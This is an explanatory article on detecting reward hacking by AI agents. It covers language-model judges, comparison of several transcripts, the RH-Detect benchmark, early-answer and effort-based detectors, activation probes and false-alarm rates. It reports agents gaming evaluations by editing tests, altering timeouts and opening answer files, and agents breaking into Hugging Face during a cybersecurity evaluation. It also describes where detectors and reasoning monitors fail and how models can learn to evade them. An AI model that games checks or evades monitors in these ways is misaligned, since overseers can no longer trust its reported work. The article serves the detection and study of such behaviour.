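In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every cheat as a success, however, credits the model with work it didn't do.

Cheating can also do harm outside the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

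### Judging one transcript or comparing several

CheatBench includes deliberately planted opportunities to cheat, so evaluators know where to look for reward hacking. Developers who want to catch it during training or ordinary use need a detector that works without that knowledge. They usually use another language model, which reads a transcript of the agent's prompts, actions and results and judges whether the agent hacked.

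A language-model judge can work well when the hack is obvious. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could hack by storing the expected outputs or editing the test files. It compared a language-model judge with running the program on hidden tests and with checking whether the agent had edited the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests, like the renaming test for train puzzles, examine only the finished answer, so they can miss that an agent copied a correct program from an answer key.

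Subtle hacks are much harder to catch. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write long coding transcripts, some with hacks and some without. Software engineers reviewed them and kept 517, of which 249 had no hacks. In one hacked transcript, a user wants faster code, and the agent changes a timeout setting instead of speeding the code up.

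The detectors judged transcripts one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45 per cent on single transcripts and 63 per cent when it could compare several. Comparison can show that one agent skipped work the others did, even if its transcript looks reasonable on its own. Detection improved when fewer transcripts in the group contained hacks. If most attempts in a group contain the same hack, the detector has fewer attempts without it for comparison, so this method may work less well as hacking becomes common in training.

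These percentages are macro F1 scores, which are not the share of hacks that the detector caught. For one class, hacked or clean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each class, hacked or clean, precision is the share of the detector's verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores. On all 517 transcripts, a detector that caught 32 of the 268 hacks and raised no false alarms would score 21 per cent on hacks and 68 per cent on clean transcripts, for a macro F1 of about 45 per cent. GPT-5.2 also scored 45 per cent, which is lower than the roughly 50 per cent expected from flipping a coin for each transcript.

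The detectors were worse at recognising hacks that depended on the meaning of the code than hacks that depended on its form. A disabled test is visible in the code, but recognising that a program avoids the real problem requires knowing what the program was meant to do. The human reviewers did well on both kinds.

### Eleven datasets, six detectors

A detector that does well on one set of hacks may do badly on another. To compare detectors more fairly, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) converted eleven public datasets, with 92,761 entries in total, to a common format in *RH-Detect*. They tested six language models with no special training as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets, including the coding transcripts used with GPT-5.2. The next table omits one detector, Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before they finished testing it. AUROC measures how well the suspicion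 scores separate hacks from clean responses.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 0.960 | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 0.962 | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 0.936 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 0.890 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 0.817 | 35.3% |

The best results look much stronger than GPT-5.2's, but the two studies used different measures and prompts, and most of the RH-Detect examples are easier. On the two datasets of long transcripts with tool use, the four strongest detectors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that these transcripts also differ in length, subject and kind of hack, so tool use may not be the cause. The drop still matters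 because agents that use tools over many steps can do the most damage by hacking.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The four strongest detectors classified at least 98 per cent of examples correctly when the hack changed the code that computes the reward. When the hack interfered with the surrounding software, for instance by altering a timeout, they classified 54 to 72 per cent correctly, though this group had at most 43 examples.

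Showing the detector more of the transcript does not always help. When Quan and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the AUROC of a small detector, Qwen3.5-4B, rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while that of the stronger Qwen Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950. Plausible reasoning may have misled the smaller model more easily, or the smaller model may have processed the longer text less reliably.

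### Answers that need too little reasoning

A transcript may contain no sign of a hack. A model that finds the answer in a leaked file can write a convincing derivation and never mention the file. Some detectors therefore test whether the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

An early-answer detector interrupts the reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after a tenth of the reasoning, the remaining steps probably didn't determine that answer. An effort-based detector also interrupts the reasoning but measures how often the resulting answers earn reward. A model that takes a shortcut can usually earn reward after little reasoning, while a model that solves the task honestly needs most of its reasoning first.

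Suppose researchers stop two models at the start of their reasoning, at three evenly spaced points and at the end. These are the shares of answers that pass the verifier:

| Reasoning completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 36% |
| Second model | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Both models get full marks when allowed to finish, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. The second model's high average suggests that it already had the answer or an easy way to satisfy the verifier. The early-answer method doesn't need a verifier, so researchers can use it on questions without a stored answer. But it can't show whether the answer a model settles on early is correct.

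Neither method proves that a model hacked the reward. The model may have learned the answer in training, as Qwen2.5 seems to have done on MATH-500, or the question may be so easy that it hardly needs reasoning. Researchers would therefore have to compare the result with honest solutions to equally hard problems. The solution judge used for science problems can identify which step is missing, but it evaluates only what the model wrote.

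These methods are also poorly suited to long tasks, where cheating may take more effort than it does in a single answer. Claude Opus 5 opened its colleague's protein designs only after seven honest attempts. An effort-based detector would measure a lot of work before any success, much as it would in an honest run. In such a case, opening the file is much better evidence of cheating.

### Reading internal activations

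A detector can also use the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads and writes. The simplest version is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from runs they have labelled as hacked or clean, then fit a set of weights w and a constant b that best separate the two groups. For a new activation h, the estimated probability of a hack is

P(hack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

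where w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. A total of 0 means an even chance of a hack, and a higher total means a hack is more likely.

The probe can produce a score at every token, so in principle it could stop an agent before it acts. It also doesn't need the model's written reasoning to reveal reward hacking. This could matter more as models change, because OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

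But a probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups. If most of the hacked runs involve test files and most of the clean ones don't, it may learn to recognise test files. It would then flag an agent that is legitimately repairing a test and miss one that is copying a competitor's report. Researchers can check for this by including clean runs that involve the same files as the hacked ones. Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, which users of a closed model don't have. Effort-based detectors need less access, but they still require control over where the reasoning stops.

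### False alarms when hacking is rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of clean responses in RH-Detect. Suppose it also catches 90 per cent of hacks, about what its accuracy would imply if half the examples were hacks. If a share p of all runs contain a hack, the precision of its alarms is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.035(1 − p))

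If a model hacks in 0.8 per cent of runs, 10,000 runs contain 80 hacks, of which the detector catches 72. It also flags about 347 of the 9,920 clean runs, so only 72 of its 419 alarms are correct, a precision of 17 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for higher hacking rates, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK cybersecurity tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's tracker.

| Hacking rate | Hacks caught per 10,000 runs | False alarms | Precision |
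|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 72 | 347 | 17% |
| 12.6% | 1,134 | 306 | 79% |
| 62.8% | 5,652 | 130 | 98% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but the number of clean runs that could set off a false alarm changes. At a hacking rate of 1 per cent, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the hacks must flag no more than about one clean run in a thousand to reach 90 per cent precision.

False alarms also inflate estimates of how often a model hacks, as they could for the solution judge. At a true rate of 0.8 per cent, this detector flags 4.2 per cent of runs. Researchers can correct for this if they know its error rates:

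estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of hacks caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 4.2 per cent of runs, and it catches 90 per cent of runs with hacking and wrongly flags 3.5 per cent of those without. The estimated hacking rate is then (4.2 − 3.5)/(90 − 3.5), or about 0.8 per cent. If evaluators thought the false-alarm rate was 2.5 per cent, they would instead estimate a hacking rate of about 1.9 per cent. When hacking is rare, a small mistake in the detector's assumed error rates affects the estimate more than adding a large number of runs. People may need to review the flagged runs, along with a random sample of the others to see what the detector missed.

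Even an imprecise detector can be useful for deciding which training runs to inspect. Using its score as a penalty is riskier, because the detector then becomes part of the reward, and the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to hack. Mazeika describes a version of this problem, in which training inadvertently teaches models that evading a monitor is the most efficient way to earn reward.

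### Detectors and new kinds of hack

Distribution shift also affects detectors. A probe or a finetuned detector learns from known hacks, so it may work less well if the next model uses a different one. Feng and colleagues' safety monitor had the same weakness with unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Quan and colleagues tested whether a reward hacking detector works on unfamiliar datasets by finetuning it on some of their six datasets and testing it on one they had left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training improved average AUROC on five of the six. On the sixth, they tried reinforcement learning and got only a slight improvement. Training on varied hacks therefore often helps with new sources, but these results don't guarantee that a detector will recognise a new type of hack, because two datasets can contain the same trick in different formats.

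Overall scores can hide such failures. If one dataset contains mostly obvious hacks and another mostly easy clean examples, a detector could achieve a high AUROC on the combined data by ranking the first dataset above the second, even if it separated hacks from clean responses poorly within each. Computing AUROC separately for each dataset and averaging the results avoids this. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 0.943 by that measure, compared with 0.962 on the combined data, so most of its success doesn't depend on differences between the datasets.

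A detector that compares several transcripts may be better at catching a new hack, because it can flag one agent's unusual behavior without examples of that hack. It would still have trouble detecting a hack that every agent in the group used, and it might flag an unusual but honest solution. Early-answer and effort-based detectors also don't need examples of each hack, but they work only on hacks that make the answer easier to reach.

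### Hacking rates are not a measure of distribution shift

None of these hacking rates measures distribution shift by itself. To show that unfamiliar inputs cause hacking, a test would have to vary how familiar the task is while keeping its difficulty and the opportunity to cheat the same. CheatBench's ten categories differ in all three. An open mathematical conjecture is probably less familiar to a model than a software repair, but it is also far harder, and the two tasks offer different ways to cheat. Gray Swan's private items are new to the models, but a new item can still closely resemble thousands of others in the training data.

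Hacking rates can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to familiarity. In the chess experiment, changing one sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's engine use by 75 percentage points, although the game and the available engine stayed the same. The new wording probably changed how the agent interpreted the user's intent.

The comparison of harnesses comes closest to testing familiarity. Developers probably train their models largely in their own harnesses, so a general harness may be less familiar. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated far more in the general harness, and its rate rose from zero to 100 per cent on both creative writing and drawing. GPT-6 Astra's average rate hardly changed. But the harness also changes the tools and instructions, which could have made cheating easier or removed a warning against it. Phan and colleagues didn't separate these effects from that of familiarity.

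The rates also don't distinguish habit from reward-seeking. That would take an experiment such as contrastive belief training. Alongside it, researchers could test the effect of familiarity by giving the same agent equally hard tasks in a well-known programming language and a newly invented one, with the same answer file accessible in both.
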